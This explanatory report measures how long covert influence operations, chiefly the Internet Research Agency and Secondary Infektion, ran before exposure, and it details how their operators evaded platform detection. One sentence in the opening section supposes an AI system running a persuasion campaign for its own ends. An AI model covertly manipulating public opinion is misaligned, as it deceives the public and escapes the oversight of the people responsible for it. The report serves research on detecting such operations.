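# How long covert influence operations ran before public exposure

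## What counts as exposure and how the delay is measured

A covert influence operation is an organised effort to sway a public, or its leaders, while hiding who is behind it. The usual tools are fake social media accounts, websites that pose as local newspapers, forged letters and invented experts. States, political parties and firms that sell the service all run such operations. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) reports that the company, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has broken up hundreds of operations from 81 countries since it began publishing its findings in 2017, including 53 from Russia, 41 from Iran and 14 from China.

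Some operations run for a few weeks before anyone identifies them, and others run for years. The delay matters because it determines how long operators can influence an audience undisturbed. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023), a study of what language models might add to propaganda, lists detectability as one limit on an operation's effect, because an operation is less likely to have an impact if platforms or researchers discover it quickly. The prospect of removal also changes what propagandists attempt, since a believable persona takes a long time to build and may not seem worth the effort. Past delays are also some of the little evidence available on how long people might take to notice an AI system running a persuasion campaign for its own ends.

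### Propaganda, advertising and hacking

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) uses a broad definition, covering any deceptive attempt to manipulate opinion or political outcomes by people who conceal their identity or intentions. *Introducing the Online Political Influence Efforts dataset*, an academic catalogue, uses a narrower one. It includes only campaigns by a state or by the ruling party of an autocracy, with content that appears to come from the country it targets. That rule would exclude many operations. Nimmo and Gleicher (2023), in *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report, First Quarter 2023*, attributed three of six newly removed networks to private entities, including an IT company in China and a marketing firm in the United States. A private firm may also have an unidentified state client, so the broad definition is safer for a study of delays.

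Open propaganda does not count as a covert operation. A state broadcaster also tries to sway its viewers, but they can find out who owns the channel. In *Attributing Information Influence Operations*, a study for two NATO and European research centres, Pamment and Smith (2022) call attribution relatively straightforward in such cases, unless the broadcast is a forgery.

An ordinary advertisement is open in the same way. Meta's *Inauthentic behaviour* rules forbid advertisers to deceive users about their identity or the origin of their content, but covert operators still buy advertisements. *Q2 2023 Adversarial Threat Report* (Nimmo, Torrey and colleagues, 2023) describes a network of fictitious brands in Türkiye that spent about $667,000 on Facebook advertising. A paid advertisement therefore counts as open only if the audience can tell who is speaking.

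Meta counts hacking separately from influence operations, and the report by Nimmo and Gleicher lists three cyber-espionage operations apart from the six influence networks. According to Pamment and Smith, forensic evidence can usually show whether an intrusion took place, but an influence operation happens inside public debate, where taking part is legal and planted messages mix with real grievances. Investigators of influence operations therefore often have no break-in from which to measure the delay before exposure.

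Some campaigns combine hacking with influence. Ghostwriter, a campaign against NATO's presence in the Baltic states and Poland, often spread forgeries through hacked websites and emails with faked senders. Cardiff University's *The Ghostwriter Campaign as a Multi-Vector Information Operation* (2023) describes a typical incident from April 2020, when the operators hacked the website of Poland's War Studies Academy and posted a forged letter in its commander's name. The letter urged Polish soldiers to rebel against American "occupying forces". Ghostwriter counts as an influence operation because the hack was a means of delivering a letter meant to change minds.

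### Coordinated inauthentic behavior

Many exposures take the form of a takedown, in which a platform removes the accounts and pages it links to an operation. Meta bases its takedowns on its rule against coordinated inauthentic behavior (CIB), the wording of which has changed over the years. Facebook's *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* (2019) described it as several accounts or Pages acting in concert to deceive people about their identity and their activities. By August 2023, Nimmo and colleagues defined it as "coordinated efforts to manipulate public debate for a strategic goal", with fake accounts central to the operation.

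Meta's current policy, *Inauthentic Behavior*, defines CIB as a particularly sophisticated form of inauthentic behavior in which false identities are central and the operators use adversarial methods to evade detection or appear authentic. The page's change log shows that Meta deleted an earlier requirement that the network primarily seek to manipulate public debate. Meta calls the same conduct foreign interference if the operators are in a different country from their audience.

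Through all these versions, Meta has said that it acts on behavior rather than content, so it can remove a network that posted nothing false and leave up a falsehood that a real person posts under their own name. Its totals need careful reading because they combine takedowns made under different wordings in different years. Meta also does not publish every removal, so an operation's absence from the reports does not prove that the company missed it.

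### Five dates and two lags

Five dates describe the public life of an operation. The right-hand column of the table applies them to an invented case, in which fake residents' groups campaign against a new naval port.

| Date | Meaning | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| First known activity | The earliest act that anyone has traced to the operation | 1 March 2018: a fake residents' page publishes its first article |
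| First public doubt | The first time anyone publicly questioned a single item | 1 June 2018: a local newspaper shows that a harbourmaster's letter on the page is a forgery |
| Exposure | The first public report that describes the activity as one coordinated, deceptive operation | 1 March 2020: a university team connects the page to forty others and to three websites |
| Attribution | A public finding, with evidence, of which state, organisation or people ran it | 1 March 2023: prosecutors publish invoices that name a public relations firm |
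| Last known activity | The latest act that anyone has traced to the operation | 12 May 2023: one surviving account posts about the port |

Two differences between these dates do most of the work:

detection lag = exposure − first known activity

attribution lag = attribution − first known activity

For the port campaign, the detection lag is two years and the attribution lag is five. A local newspaper caught one letter after three months, but it did not know about the forty other pages, and the campaign ran for another 21 months before anyone described it as a campaign. Any of these three intervals could correctly be reported as the time to exposure, so comparing the three-month figure for one case with the five-year figure for another would show a large difference where none existed.

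The figures can also change after the fact. Suppose that in 2024 a researcher finds a blog post by the same operators from March 2016. The detection lag becomes four years and the attribution lag seven, although the dates of detection and attribution haven't changed. Or suppose that the platform worked out that one group ran a dozen of the pages and quietly deleted them in September 2019. The company then knew about the group after 18 months, while the public found out after 24.

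### Why the dates move

The Ghostwriter campaign shows most of these problems. In *'Ghostwriter' Influence Campaign*, written for the cyber-security company Mandiant, Foster, Riddell and colleagues (2020) publicly linked the incidents on 28 July 2020 and dated the campaign from "at least March 2017", a detection lag of three years and four months. Mandiant's *Ghostwriter update* then added more than twenty incidents, and a later Cardiff University timeline begins in the summer of 2016, which extends the lag to about four years. Some growth like this is expected, because after an exposure investigators know which pseudonyms, websites and habits to search for.

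Technical records give firmer dates, but sometimes for the wrong event. An account or group may be older than the operation using it, because operators sometimes acquire existing ones. Nimmo and colleagues found Facebook Groups in a Turkish network that had changed their names and apparently their owners. A website may also sit unused after it is registered. The campaign that OpenAI exposed in August 2026 promoted a supposed think tank, the International Burke Institute, whose website was registered in February 2025, 18 months earlier. The articles that OpenAI sampled from the site date from September 2025 onward, and counting from then would give a delay of 11 months.

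The first public doubt about Ghostwriter came in February 2017, when Lithuanian officials, news outlets and fact-checkers debunked a story that German soldiers had raped a Lithuanian girl, as Cardiff University recounts. That was a month before the start date that Foster and colleagues later gave for the campaign, and almost three and a half years before they exposed it. NATO's secretary general and the German chancellor both responded to the story in 2017 and left open who was behind it. More debunkings followed, one story at a time. The Cardiff study calls this "linkage blindness", a term from criminology for when several police forces pursue the same offender, each with part of the picture, and none can put the parts together. In many other cases the first doubt can't be recovered. It may have been a reader's comment, which a takedown deletes along with the post.

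The exposure date depends on a publication, which can come months after some people know about the operation. Mandiant sells reports to subscribers, who can read about an incident before the public does. Meta issued monthly reports on coordinated inauthentic behavior for much of 2021 but had moved to semiannual ones by 2026, so the public may not learn of a network removed in spring until autumn unless the company announces it separately. Intelligence services may never publish at all. People may also know about an organisation but not its accounts. A newspaper can describe a firm's office, wages and working hours while nobody outside the firm can name any of the personas it runs abroad. Such a firm needs two exposure dates, one for the organisation and one for the accounts.

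Microsoft Threat Analysis Center's *An attribution model for influence operations* (2023) grades its attributions as low, moderate or high confidence, and warns that even high-confidence ones can be wrong. One difficulty is the false flag, in which one country designs a persona to look like another country's work. In September 2021 Germany and the European Union linked the Ghostwriter operation to Russia. In November Mandiant tied the hacking group behind it to the Belarusian government, without ruling out Russian involvement. Cardiff University reports a consensus by 2023 that Belarus has the leading role. The attribution lag is about the same whether it is measured to September or November, although the country named is different.

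Pamment and Smith found that platforms usually state who was responsible for an operation but rarely share the data behind the statement. They often name a contractor, or "individuals associated with" a government, rather than the government itself. Such an attribution has a clear date, but outsiders cannot check it, and the sponsor may remain unknown.

Last known activity is the least reliable of the five. Doppelganger, a Russian campaign that Meta first reported in 2022, abruptly stopped on Meta's platforms early in 2026, but according to Meta it returned a month later. A history written during that month would have given the wrong end date.

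### Four kinds of exposer

Journalists, platforms, outside researchers and governments have each exposed operations, but they have access to very different evidence. Pamment and Smith sort the evidence into open sources, proprietary data held by companies, and classified intelligence.

Journalists can persuade insiders to talk and can join closed groups under assumed names. They also use material that most academics avoid, such as the leaked or purchased phone records, passport forms and airline bookings that the investigative outlet Bellingcat has worked with. Pamment and Smith note that journalists use leaked data far more than researchers do. Journalists seldom have the technical records that would link a particular account to a particular operator, which is one reason they may find an organisation long before anyone finds its accounts.

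Platforms hold those records. They can see when an account was created, which email address and internet connection its owner used, and what happens in private groups. But they can see only activity on their own service, and Nimmo and colleagues write that every party has a "unique but limited view". AI developers have recently joined this group. In the Burke Institute case, OpenAI could read the operators' Russian-language instructions to hide any linguistic sign that they were Russian. But its models had not produced the articles on the institute's website, and the company could not establish how several real people in Israel who seemed to represent the institute were connected to the operators. Platforms also have reasons not to disclose what they find. Pamment and Smith list access to markets, fear of retaliatory regulation, and an interest in presenting each operation as an anomaly rather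 than a flaw in the product.

Outside researchers at universities, think tanks and security companies can follow one operation across many platforms and years, as Mandiant did with Ghostwriter, but they are less independent than they appear. Of 59 research reports that Pamment and Smith reviewed, 19 made their own attribution, 26 repeated someone else's, and ten added evidence to an existing one. Three American organisations, Graphika, the Atlantic Council and the Stanford Internet Observatory, produced half of the reports, and all three had data-sharing arrangements that gave them advance notice of takedowns. When a platform and a research group publish on the same day, the two reports may well reflect a single discovery. Russia accounts for nearly half of the attributions in the sample, and Pamment and Smith think that researchers' familiarity with Russian methods has skewed the figure.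 Operations that nobody has exposed are missing, which makes the known delays look shorter than the true ones.

Governments can intercept communications, run informants and obtain company data by warrant, so they are best placed to prove who gave the orders. They are the most reluctant to publish, because disclosure can endanger sources and damage relations with the accused state. The date of a government's statement shows when officials decided to speak, which may be long after they knew. Even then, they withhold much of the evidence. Pamment and Smith found redactions on 40% of the 448 pages of the Mueller report, the American special counsel's account of Russian interference in the 2016 election. The section on influence operations was the most heavily redacted, with 46% of its content blacked out.

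## The Internet Research Agency: named within weeks, its American accounts exposed after three years

The Internet Research Agency was a company in St Petersburg that paid people to post political messages under invented identities, at first for Russian readers and later also for Americans. Russian reporters described the company in September 2013, within weeks of its registration. Facebook announced in September 2017 that it had found the company's network of accounts aimed at Americans, which had been active through the 2016 presidential election.

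### A job advertisement in 2013

The first public description of the agency came from Natalya Lvova, who answered an advertisement for an "internet operator" and wrote about her visit on VK, a Russian social network. According to *How They Did It*, the Global Investigative Journalism Network's history of the case, she found that each employee had to write about 100 comments a day. A coordinator told her that staff had spent the previous day supporting Sergei Sobyanin, who was running for re-election as mayor of Moscow, and were now slandering his rival Alexei Navalny.

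Two reporters, apparently alerted by her post, then posed as applicants. The agency photocopied applicants' passports but did nothing to check who they were. Alexandra Garmazhapova of the independent newspaper Novaya Gazeta walked past doors marked for bloggers, commentators, social media specialists and a "rapid reaction department". The manager who interviewed her, Aleksey Soskovets, told her that search engines sometimes ban robots, so the company had decided to use people. Andrei Soshnikov of Moy Rayon, a local paper, took a writing test. Soon after he left the building, Soskovets phoned him to ask whether he belonged to the opposition. Soshnikov later published links to some of the staff's blog posts.

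Novaya Gazeta published Garmazhapova's article on 9 September 2013, 45 days after the agency registered as a company on 26 July. The work probably started earlier, because screenshots in the office showed the staff's attacks on the Russian edition of Forbes from May 2013. Counting from May, exposure still took only about four months. The agency needed so many writers that it had to advertise for them, and a reporter could get inside by answering the advertisement.

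### Leaked emails in 2014

The American operation began the following spring. By April 2014, the agency had formed a department sometimes called the "translator project", according to the U.S. Department of Justice's February 2018 indictment, *United States of America v. Internet Research Agency LLC*. Its staff targeted American audiences on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and Twitter.

The American public learned of the project within about two months. The hacker collective Anonymous International obtained several hundred emails sent to the project's manager, Igor Osadchy, and shared them with a reporter. BuzzFeed's *Documents Show How Russia's Troll Army Hit America* appeared in June 2014 and set out the daily quotas. Each worker was to post 50 comments on news articles, run six Facebook accounts and ten Twitter accounts, and tweet 50 times. The April budget listed 25 employees and costs of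 more than $75,000.

A second batch of documents followed a day after the first article. BuzzFeed News' *New Leaked Documents Show Russian Trolls Targeting Obama, Harry Potter Fans* reported the results of a trial that began on 10 April. The staff left more than 2,500 comments on 30 news websites, sent 1,220 tweets from 12 accounts, wrote 85 Facebook posts and made five YouTube videos. They concluded that reasoned comments on CNN's website went unnoticed, while aggressive ones addressed to another user got a reaction.

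The two articles identified the right company, target, starting month and a few account names, but they could not prove that the leaked documents were genuine. Osadchy said that he had never worked for the agency and called the leak an "unsuccessful provocation", and BuzzFeed conceded that authenticating such material was not easy. WorldNetDaily, one of the targeted websites, told the reporter that it could not monitor whether Russian trolls had besieged it, and the other outlets did not reply.

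The trial also looked too inept to worry about. Most of the comments were in barely coherent English, and only 50 people had watched a video made for Harry Potter fans before the reporter opened it. Hettena, a journalist who later wrote about the agency, notes that few people paid attention to the leak. The documents described a test, and a leak in June 2014 could not have listed accounts the agency had yet to create.

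According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the agency's staff responded to press coverage between June 2014 and June 2015 by deleting email accounts they had used for their American work. From June 2014, the agency also operated through a series of other companies, such as MediaSintez and GlavSet, which obscured what it was doing. Early publicity may therefore have made the operation harder to follow.

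### Adrian Chen's list

On 11 September 2014 dozens of Twitter accounts falsely reported an explosion at a chemical plant in St Mary Parish, Louisiana. They sent hundreds of tweets, many to journalists and politicians, and shared a doctored CNN page and a video in which the Islamic State group supposedly claimed responsibility. In *The New York Times Magazine* in June 2015, Adrian Chen traced the hoax, and a false report of an Ebola outbreak in Atlanta, to the Internet Research Agency.

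Chen explained his method in WUWM's *Russian Trolls Spread False Information On The Internet* (2015), a radio interview. After reading the BuzzFeed article, he began following some of the accounts, which led him to more elaborate hoaxes. He also travelled to St Petersburg and interviewed former agency employees. His article connected accounts that posed as ordinary Americans with a named employer, 14 months after the translator project began.

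Like most journalists, Chen had no login or payment records, so he could find only accounts with a visible connection to the ones he already followed. He was also unsure what the hoaxes were for, and said on PBS NewsHour that it was unclear how they related to the agency's routine work of praising Vladimir Putin and attacking Barack Obama.

Chen's list of accounts nevertheless came close to revealing the election campaign while it was happening. In a December 2015 podcast, later quoted in Business Insider's *Before the DNC hack, Russian internet trolls were being hired to pose*, he said he still checked the list once in a while and that many of the accounts had turned into fake conservatives tweeting about Donald Trump. He did not know who was paying for it. This was 11 months before the election and 21 months before Facebook's announcement.

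### An assessment without account names

Before the election, American officials publicly accused Russia of hacking. In October 2016, the Department of Homeland Security and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) issued a joint statement blaming senior Russian officials for a campaign of stealing and leaking material to interfere in the vote, according to the House Intelligence Committee Democrats' *Exposing Russia's Effort to Sow Discord Online*. After the election, ODNI's broader assessment, *Background to "Assessing Russian Activities and Intentions in Recent US Elections"* (2017), published on 6 January, concluded with high confidence that Putin had ordered a campaign to influence the vote. It listed paid social media users, or "trolls", among the methods, along with hacking and state media.

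The assessment made the agency widely known in the United States, but as GIJN points out, it identified no specific accounts. ODNI withheld the supporting information to protect its sources and methods, so someone who followed a suspicious Facebook page in January 2017 could not check it against the government's findings. A platform first announced that it had found the accounts eight months later.

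### Why the company did not lead to its accounts

By the spring of 2015 the Russian press had published the agency's address, wages and many of its instructions, and had named its likely owner. Novaya Gazeta had connected the agency in 2014 to Yevgeny Prigozhin, a businessman with large government contracts, and BuzzFeed had seen payments in the leaked emails that involved an accountant at Concord, his catering group. Global Voices (2015) called the existence of the paid commenters "an open secret" and said more than 400 people worked at 55 Savushkina Street.

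In March 2015, about 20 months after the agency's registration, Moy Rayon and Novaya Gazeta published a leaked list of more than 500 troll accounts. The agency was then filling Russian websites with claims about the murder of the opposition politician Boris Nemtsov. Leaked instructions also listed mass shootings, police violence, health insurance and government surveillance as American problems to write about. Facebook found the agency's advertisements about guns and race two and a half years later.

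Most people who left the agency and talked to reporters had worked on the Russian side. Lyudmila Savchuk, an activist who took a job there to investigate it, wrote for a Russian blogging department. She knew that some colleagues posted in English and had seen staff working on Facebook and Twitter, but she did not run those accounts. Marat Burkhard told RFE/RL, a broadcaster funded by the US government, that he commented on Russian forums and that "special people" handled Facebook. At its height, the American department had just over 80 of the agency's estimated 800 to 900 staff, so an infiltrator was unlikely to end up in it by chance.

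The American team also made its accounts look American to the platforms. Prosecutors say it connected to Facebook and Twitter through rented servers in the United States, which hid that the connections came from Russia. Its members opened hundreds of email accounts with American providers under false names and used them to register social media accounts. Staff worked day and night shifts to post at suitable hours for American time zones, and managers circulated lists of American holidays. By 2016 staff were also using real people's stolen Social Security numbers and birth dates.

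The accounts also changed. The 2014 trial relied mostly on comments under news articles, which other readers could easily recognise as the work of paid Russians. The agency then built Facebook pages and Instagram accounts around American causes, with names such as "Secured Borders", "Blacktivist" and "Heart of Texas". The account names leaked in 2014 would not have helped anyone identify them. Supervisors reviewed posts and told the writers how to make them look authentic. By 2016, some of these groups had hundreds of thousands of followers.

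Facebook, on the other hand, had records of the accounts' activity and could have read about the agency in the newspapers. It isn't clear from the published record why the company failed to connect the accounts to the agency before 2017. It may not have searched for this kind of political deception, or it may have searched and been misled by the American servers. Press reports had provided enough information for someone with access to Facebook's data to begin investigating in June 2014.

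### What the advertising records revealed

Facebook found the network by reviewing its advertising sales after people asked, following the election, whether the Russian campaign had bought advertisements. On 6 September 2017, Facebook's chief security officer, Alex Stamos, announced that about 470 fake accounts and Pages had spent approximately $100,000 on roughly 3,000 advertisements between June 2015 and May 2017 (Stamos, 2017). The accounts and Pages were connected to one another and "likely operated out of Russia". Facebook had shut down those that were still active.

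Most of the advertisements dealt with divisive subjects such as immigration, gun rights, race and LGBT issues, and took positions across the political spectrum. They did not mention the election, voting or a candidate, so a search for election advertising alone would have missed them.

Stamos also described a second search that accepted much weaker signals, such as an advertisement bought from an American internet address by an account with its language set to Russian. That search found another 2,200 potentially political advertisements, worth about $50,000, which did not necessarily break any rule. Many people in the United States use Facebook in Russian, so the company could not simply have looked for Russians, because a search this broad also catches innocent customers.

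Buying advertisements may have exposed the operators, because each payment created a record that an ordinary post would not. The indictment describes Russian bank accounts and credit cards, often in the names of invented Americans, and PayPal accounts opened with stolen identities. But Stamos did not disclose which records linked the 470 accounts, so outsiders cannot tell how much the payments contributed.

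The paid material was a small part of the operation. According to figures collected by the House Intelligence Committee Democrats, 11.4 million Americans saw the advertisements, while the same network's 80,000 unpaid posts reached more than 126 million. The advertisement count had meanwhile risen to 3,519. If the agency had used only unpaid posts, a review of advertising would not have led to it.

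Facebook's post did not name the Internet Research Agency, but a company official identified it to *The Washington Post* the same day, RFE/RL reported. Facebook also did not release the advertisements at first. *A Russian propaganda group purchased ads on Facebook during the 2016 election* (Cooney, 2017) quotes a Facebook official who said that data policy and federal law limited what the company could share. Facebook gave the advertisements to Congress after several weeks of criticism.

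Once investigators had a confirmed set of accounts to start from, they quickly found more. Three weeks after Facebook's announcement, Twitter suspended 201 accounts linked to the ones Facebook had removed. It had identified 2,752 by the time of a congressional hearing in November, and the total later reached 3,841. Twitter also withdrew 14 accounts from its original list, some of which may have belonged to real users before the agency took them over.

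Neither company named the accounts in its first announcement. On 17 October 2017, the Russian news outlet RBC published a leaked list of the agency's most effective ones, and people could begin to check whether they had followed any of them. In *Continuing Transparency on Russian Activity*, Facebook promised its users a tool for this by the end of the year, covering pages and Instagram accounts from January 2015 to August 2017.

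### What the indictment and the Senate's reports added

On 16 February 2018 a grand jury charged 13 Russians and three companies, including the agency and Concord. The indictment included details of the agency's internal workings that were missing from Facebook's figures. Two employees had toured the United States for three weeks in June 2014 to gather intelligence. By September 2016 the monthly budget for the wider project, which also covered Russia and other countries, exceeded $1.25 million. Staff had organised rallies in American cities while posing as activists who couldn't attend in person, and had paid one American to build a cage on a truck and another to dress as Hillary Clinton in prison uniform.

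It also included an email that one employee, Irina Kaverzina, allegedly sent to a relative a week after Facebook's announcement. "The FBI busted our activity (not a joke)," she wrote, adding that she and her colleagues had been busy covering their tracks. The announcement therefore disrupted the operation, but it also prompted employees to destroy evidence that investigators might have wanted.

American coverage treated the starting date as one of the indictment's discoveries. Illinois Public Media's *The Russia Investigations* reported that the scheme had begun earlier than previously known, in May 2014, when the agency adopted the aim of interfering in the 2016 election. The department behind the scheme existed by April 2014, a date BuzzFeed had published nearly four years before the indictment. Prosecutors still have to prove what an indictment alleges, but the leaked emails independently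 support this one on the starting date.

In December 2018, the Senate Intelligence Committee published two studies it had commissioned from outside researchers, who worked with data from the platforms. The studies found that the agency's posts on Instagram, which Stamos's announcement had not mentioned, had drawn more reactions than its posts on Facebook. One of the studies, by the University of Oxford and the research company Graphika, dated the agency's campaigns from 2013 instead of 2014. The start date might therefore move back further, depending on how much English-language activity is needed to count as an American operation.

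### The two clocks

| What became public | Start | Exposure or attribution | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | Registration, 26 July 2013 | Novaya Gazeta, 9 September 2013 | 45 days |
| The American trial | 10 April 2014 | BuzzFeed, June 2014 | About 2 months |
| The American network on Facebook | Translator project, April 2014 | Stamos, 6 September 2017 | 3 years 5 months |
| The people behind the American network | Translator project, April 2014 | Indictment, 16 February 2018 | 3 years 10 months |

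If Facebook's announcement counts as the exposure, the detection lag for the American accounts is three years and five months, and the attribution lag is three years and ten months. However, BuzzFeed had already described a coordinated and deceptive operation aimed at Americans in June 2014, and Chen did so again a year later with better evidence. Counting the BuzzFeed report as the exposure could therefore shorten the detection lag to two months.

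The longer figure better shows how long the agency could work undisturbed. The 2014 articles exposed a plan and a trial, but neither they nor Chen's article gave Americans a way to recognise the pages that later gathered most of the followers. The shorter figure, however, rules out the common explanation that the delay happened because nobody knew. The agency kept its American network for more than three years after a widely read website had described its purpose and quotas.

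The longer figure also depends on which start and attribution dates are used. The paid campaign had a lag of two years and three months, from June 2015, when the agency's Facebook advertisements began, to September 2017, when a Facebook official named the agency to a newspaper. The indictment is the better choice for the attribution date because it presented detailed evidence and named individuals.

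### Ghana, Peace Data and the later networks

The agency remained interested in American audiences after its exposure. On 21 October 2019 Facebook removed 50 Instagram accounts and one Facebook account that mostly posed as Americans, and said the network had some links to the agency. Facebook apparently found the accounts through its own investigation.

People in Ghana and Nigeria ran the second network on behalf of individuals in Russia. Facebook and Twitter removed its accounts on 12 March 2020. The staff in Ghana worked for a supposed human rights charity and posted about racism in the United States. CNN had investigated the charity with researchers at Clemson University, and Facebook acknowledged the journalists' help. Most of the accounts were created in the second half of 2019, so they had been active for well under a year.

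Peace Data was a website that posed as an independent left-wing news outlet and hired real freelance journalists, who did not know whom they were working for. On 1 September 2020, after a tip from the FBI, Facebook removed 13 accounts and two Pages connected to it. The website had started around the end of 2019 and its Facebook activity some months later, so the delay was again less than a year.

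These delays are much shorter than three years and five months, but the networks' start dates are approximate and come mostly from the age of their accounts and websites. Nobody has published internal documents for these networks like the emails and budgets used to date the 2014 operation.

Part of the improvement was probably real. By 2020 Facebook had investigators who looked for such networks, and the FBI and journalists passed on what they knew. After a detailed leak about the agency in 2014, 39 months passed before any removal of its American accounts was announced. In 2020 outside information about Peace Data reached people who could search Facebook's records and act on it. There is better evidence that the response to warnings changed than that the first warning came sooner.

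The networks were also much smaller and easier to suspect. Investigators already knew the agency's habits, and the Ghanaian and Peace Data operations had to involve outsiders who could talk to a reporter or a researcher. Knowing one operator's habits does little to help investigators detect another operator with different habits. Secondary Infektion, a separate Russian operation active since 2014, ran for more than five years before anyone connected its posts.

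## Secondary Infektion: more than five years before anyone connected the posts

Researchers gave the name Secondary Infektion to a Russian operation that planted forged documents and false stories on blogs and internet forums, mostly to provoke quarrels among countries that the Kremlin saw as hostile. The earliest known post dates from January 2014. Facebook exposed a few of the operators' accounts in May 2019, and outside researchers spent another year documenting the operation more fully. Nobody outside the operation knew who ran it or where they worked, so researchers had to start from the posts, whereas reporters could visit the Internet Research Agency's office and interview its staff.

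### Six years of posts

On 12 January 2014 a blogger who called himself Stanislav Melanich began posting on LiveJournal, a blogging site popular in Russia. His profile picture was a photograph of Alexei Navalny coloured blue, and investigators later nicknamed the blogger the Blue Man. According to Graphika's *Early Experiments with Personas*, his first posts portrayed Navalny and his colleagues as corrupt puppets of the United States. On 26 February, four days after Ukraine's president fled the country, he turned to Ukraine and rarely wrote about anything else for the next five years.

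The operators had English and German personas by the end of 2014. They moved onto Reddit and the blogging platform Medium in the spring of 2015, and their output peaked in late 2018 and early 2019.

On 6 May 2019, Facebook announced in *Removing More Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior From Russia* (Gleicher, 2019) that it had removed 16 Facebook accounts, four Pages and one Instagram account. Shortly before, it had given the account names to the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), which investigates disinformation. On 22 June, *Operation "Secondary Infektion"* (Aleksejeva, Andriukaitis and colleagues, 2019) showed that the same operators had used more than 30 platforms. Aleksejeva and colleagues named the operation after Operation Infektion, a Soviet campaign that accused the United States of creating the AIDS virus.

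In December 2019 Graphika and Reddit connected the operators to a leak of British–American trade documents. Graphika published its full account, *Exposing Secondary Infektion* (Nimmo, Francois and colleagues), in June 2020, covering at least 2,500 items in seven languages on more than 300 platforms. Ben Nimmo worked on both the DFRLab and Graphika reports, so the second is more a continuation of the first than an independent check on it.

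| What became public | Date | Time since the first known post |
|---|---|---|
| 21 accounts and Pages on Facebook and Instagram | 6 May 2019 | 5 years 4 months |
| Connected posts on more than 30 platforms | 22 June 2019 | 5 years 5 months |
| Reddit's link to the trade papers | 6 December 2019 | 5 years 11 months |
| 2,500 items on more than 300 platforms | June 2020 | 6 years 5 months |

Facebook's announcement counts as the exposure because it described the accounts as one deceptive campaign that was also active on other platforms. The detection lag is therefore five years and four months, almost two years longer than for the Internet Research Agency's American accounts. An Iranian network that Facebook exposed in 2020 had run even longer. The start date could still move earlier, because it is the date of the oldest post from a persona that Facebook found.

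Facebook's announcement revealed very little about the operation. It did not name any of the forums where the operators did most of their posting, and the Pages had about 1,100 followers. Readers could not tell whether a particular forged letter came from the same source until DFRLab published its findings or, in most cases, until Graphika released its database in June 2020.

### The path of one forged letter

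A forgery from 2018 shows how the operators usually worked. On 8 August, a Spanish-language Facebook account posted a letter that appeared to come from Spain's foreign minister, Josep Borrell. The letter warned that radical opponents of Brexit were planning to assassinate Boris Johnson to stop him from becoming prime minister. The forger misspelled the minister's name as "Borrel".

The next day, new accounts posted a Spanish article about the letter to six Reddit communities and three Spanish-language forums. On 13 August an English translation appeared on Medium under the name Matt Porter. The same day, a user called "pormatt" posted it to at least six more forums, including one for the Pakistani civil service. On 15 August an account called "Illinoiss" turned the story into a meme on FunnyJunk, a humour site. A Facebook account that posed as Irish then shared the meme with groups about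 politics.

Within about a week, the story had reached at least 13 websites in two languages. Each version seemed to come from a different person who had found it somewhere else, so a reader looking for confirmation would have found several apparently separate sources. Where a site displayed the author's profile, Aleksejeva and colleagues found that the account was created on the day of the post and had never posted anything else. They found no genuine news outlet that had repeated the story.

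### Why the posts stayed separate

An investigator who suspects one account would normally look at its other posts, its friends and its groups. The operators made this nearly impossible by posting from single-use accounts. Graphika's *The Techniques* gives the example of "jalindner", who registered on a German forum about China at 12:03 on 28 August 2018 and was last active at 12:10. In those seven minutes the user posted one article, based on a forged page from the American analysis firm Stratfor. A Reddit account created in June 2016 made its only post less than 14 minutes later. A moderator who deleted either account would have removed one post and learned nothing about the operators' other posts, and the operators would not have lost an account they planned to use again.

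Platforms can also compare private records, such as internet addresses and phone numbers. Several platforms told Graphika that the operators routinely connected through proxy servers, which hide a user's real address, and registered with internet-based phone numbers. They also disguised their language settings, so Facebook's 2017 search for accounts set to Russian would probably have missed them. Nimmo and colleagues found no sign that the operators bought advertisements, so there were no payment records to follow.

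Even a platform that noticed something could see only a small part of the operation. The operators posted on Facebook, YouTube and Reddit, but also on student forums, a Spanish property site and local websites in Latvia and Moldova. Small forums are unlikely to employ anyone to look for foreign influence operations. Someone could recognise the letter about Johnson as part of a campaign only by comparing posts on sites that had no reason to exchange information.

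The operation also attracted few readers, so there were few people who might complain. Some Reddit communities automatically rejected posts from accounts less than a day old, which kept the stories from readers there. Because these rules applied to every new account, a rejection gave moderators no particular reason to ask who had written the post.

### Early doubts about single items

Some people recognised individual posts as fakes years before Facebook's announcement. In February 2015 the operators published a Swedish article that denied a Russian aircraft had flown dangerously close to a Swedish one. One reader asked whether the author had used Google Translate, and suspected that supporters of Russian military intelligence were behind the article. Another asked what kind of "Putin troll" had written it. These are the earliest doubts with a known date, and they came about 13 months after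 the Blue Man's first post. Readers on Reddit and a German forum made similar accusations about other stories.

Governments noticed too. In May 2015 the operators published a forged letter in which the speaker of Ukraine's parliament asked an American ambassador to help President Petro Poroshenko win the Nobel Peace Prize. Ukraine's government called the letter a fake. Sputnik, a Russian state news outlet, included the denial in its English and Turkish reports on the letter but left it out of the Italian one.

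By February 2016, the interior ministry of the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia had demanded that Politgraben, a blog belonging to the operation, delete an article containing a forged letter. The blog's author published a post about the demand and was still writing hostile stories about the state in June.

In March 2016 another forgery appeared, a letter under the name of Natalia Jaresko, Ukraine's finance minister. In it, she supposedly asked a senior American diplomat to help postpone a Dutch referendum on the European Union's agreement with Ukraine. Jaresko found the letter and corrected it on Twitter, pointing out its formatting mistakes and poor English.

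Jaresko knew that her letter was a forgery because she hadn't written it. But she couldn't tell from that that the same people had forged the letter on the German blog or written the Swedish article a year earlier. Cardiff University described this linkage blindness in the Ghostwriter case. The readers who complained about Russian trolls guessed the right country, but they may well have been thinking of the Internet Research Agency. Anyone who attributed these posts to the agency would have had no reason to look for a second organisation.

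### How investigators joined the posts

Gleicher wrote only that Facebook had found the accounts through its continuing investigations into suspected Russian networks. The operators usually protected themselves by using each account only once, but they had reused several of these. The supposedly Irish account shared forged stories from March 2018 to April 2019. Three others impersonated real people connected with parliamentary work and copied their photographs and personal posts. The Blue Man had kept the same name for five years. Long-lived accounts leave more records than an account that lasts seven minutes, and those records may have given Facebook's investigators their first lead.

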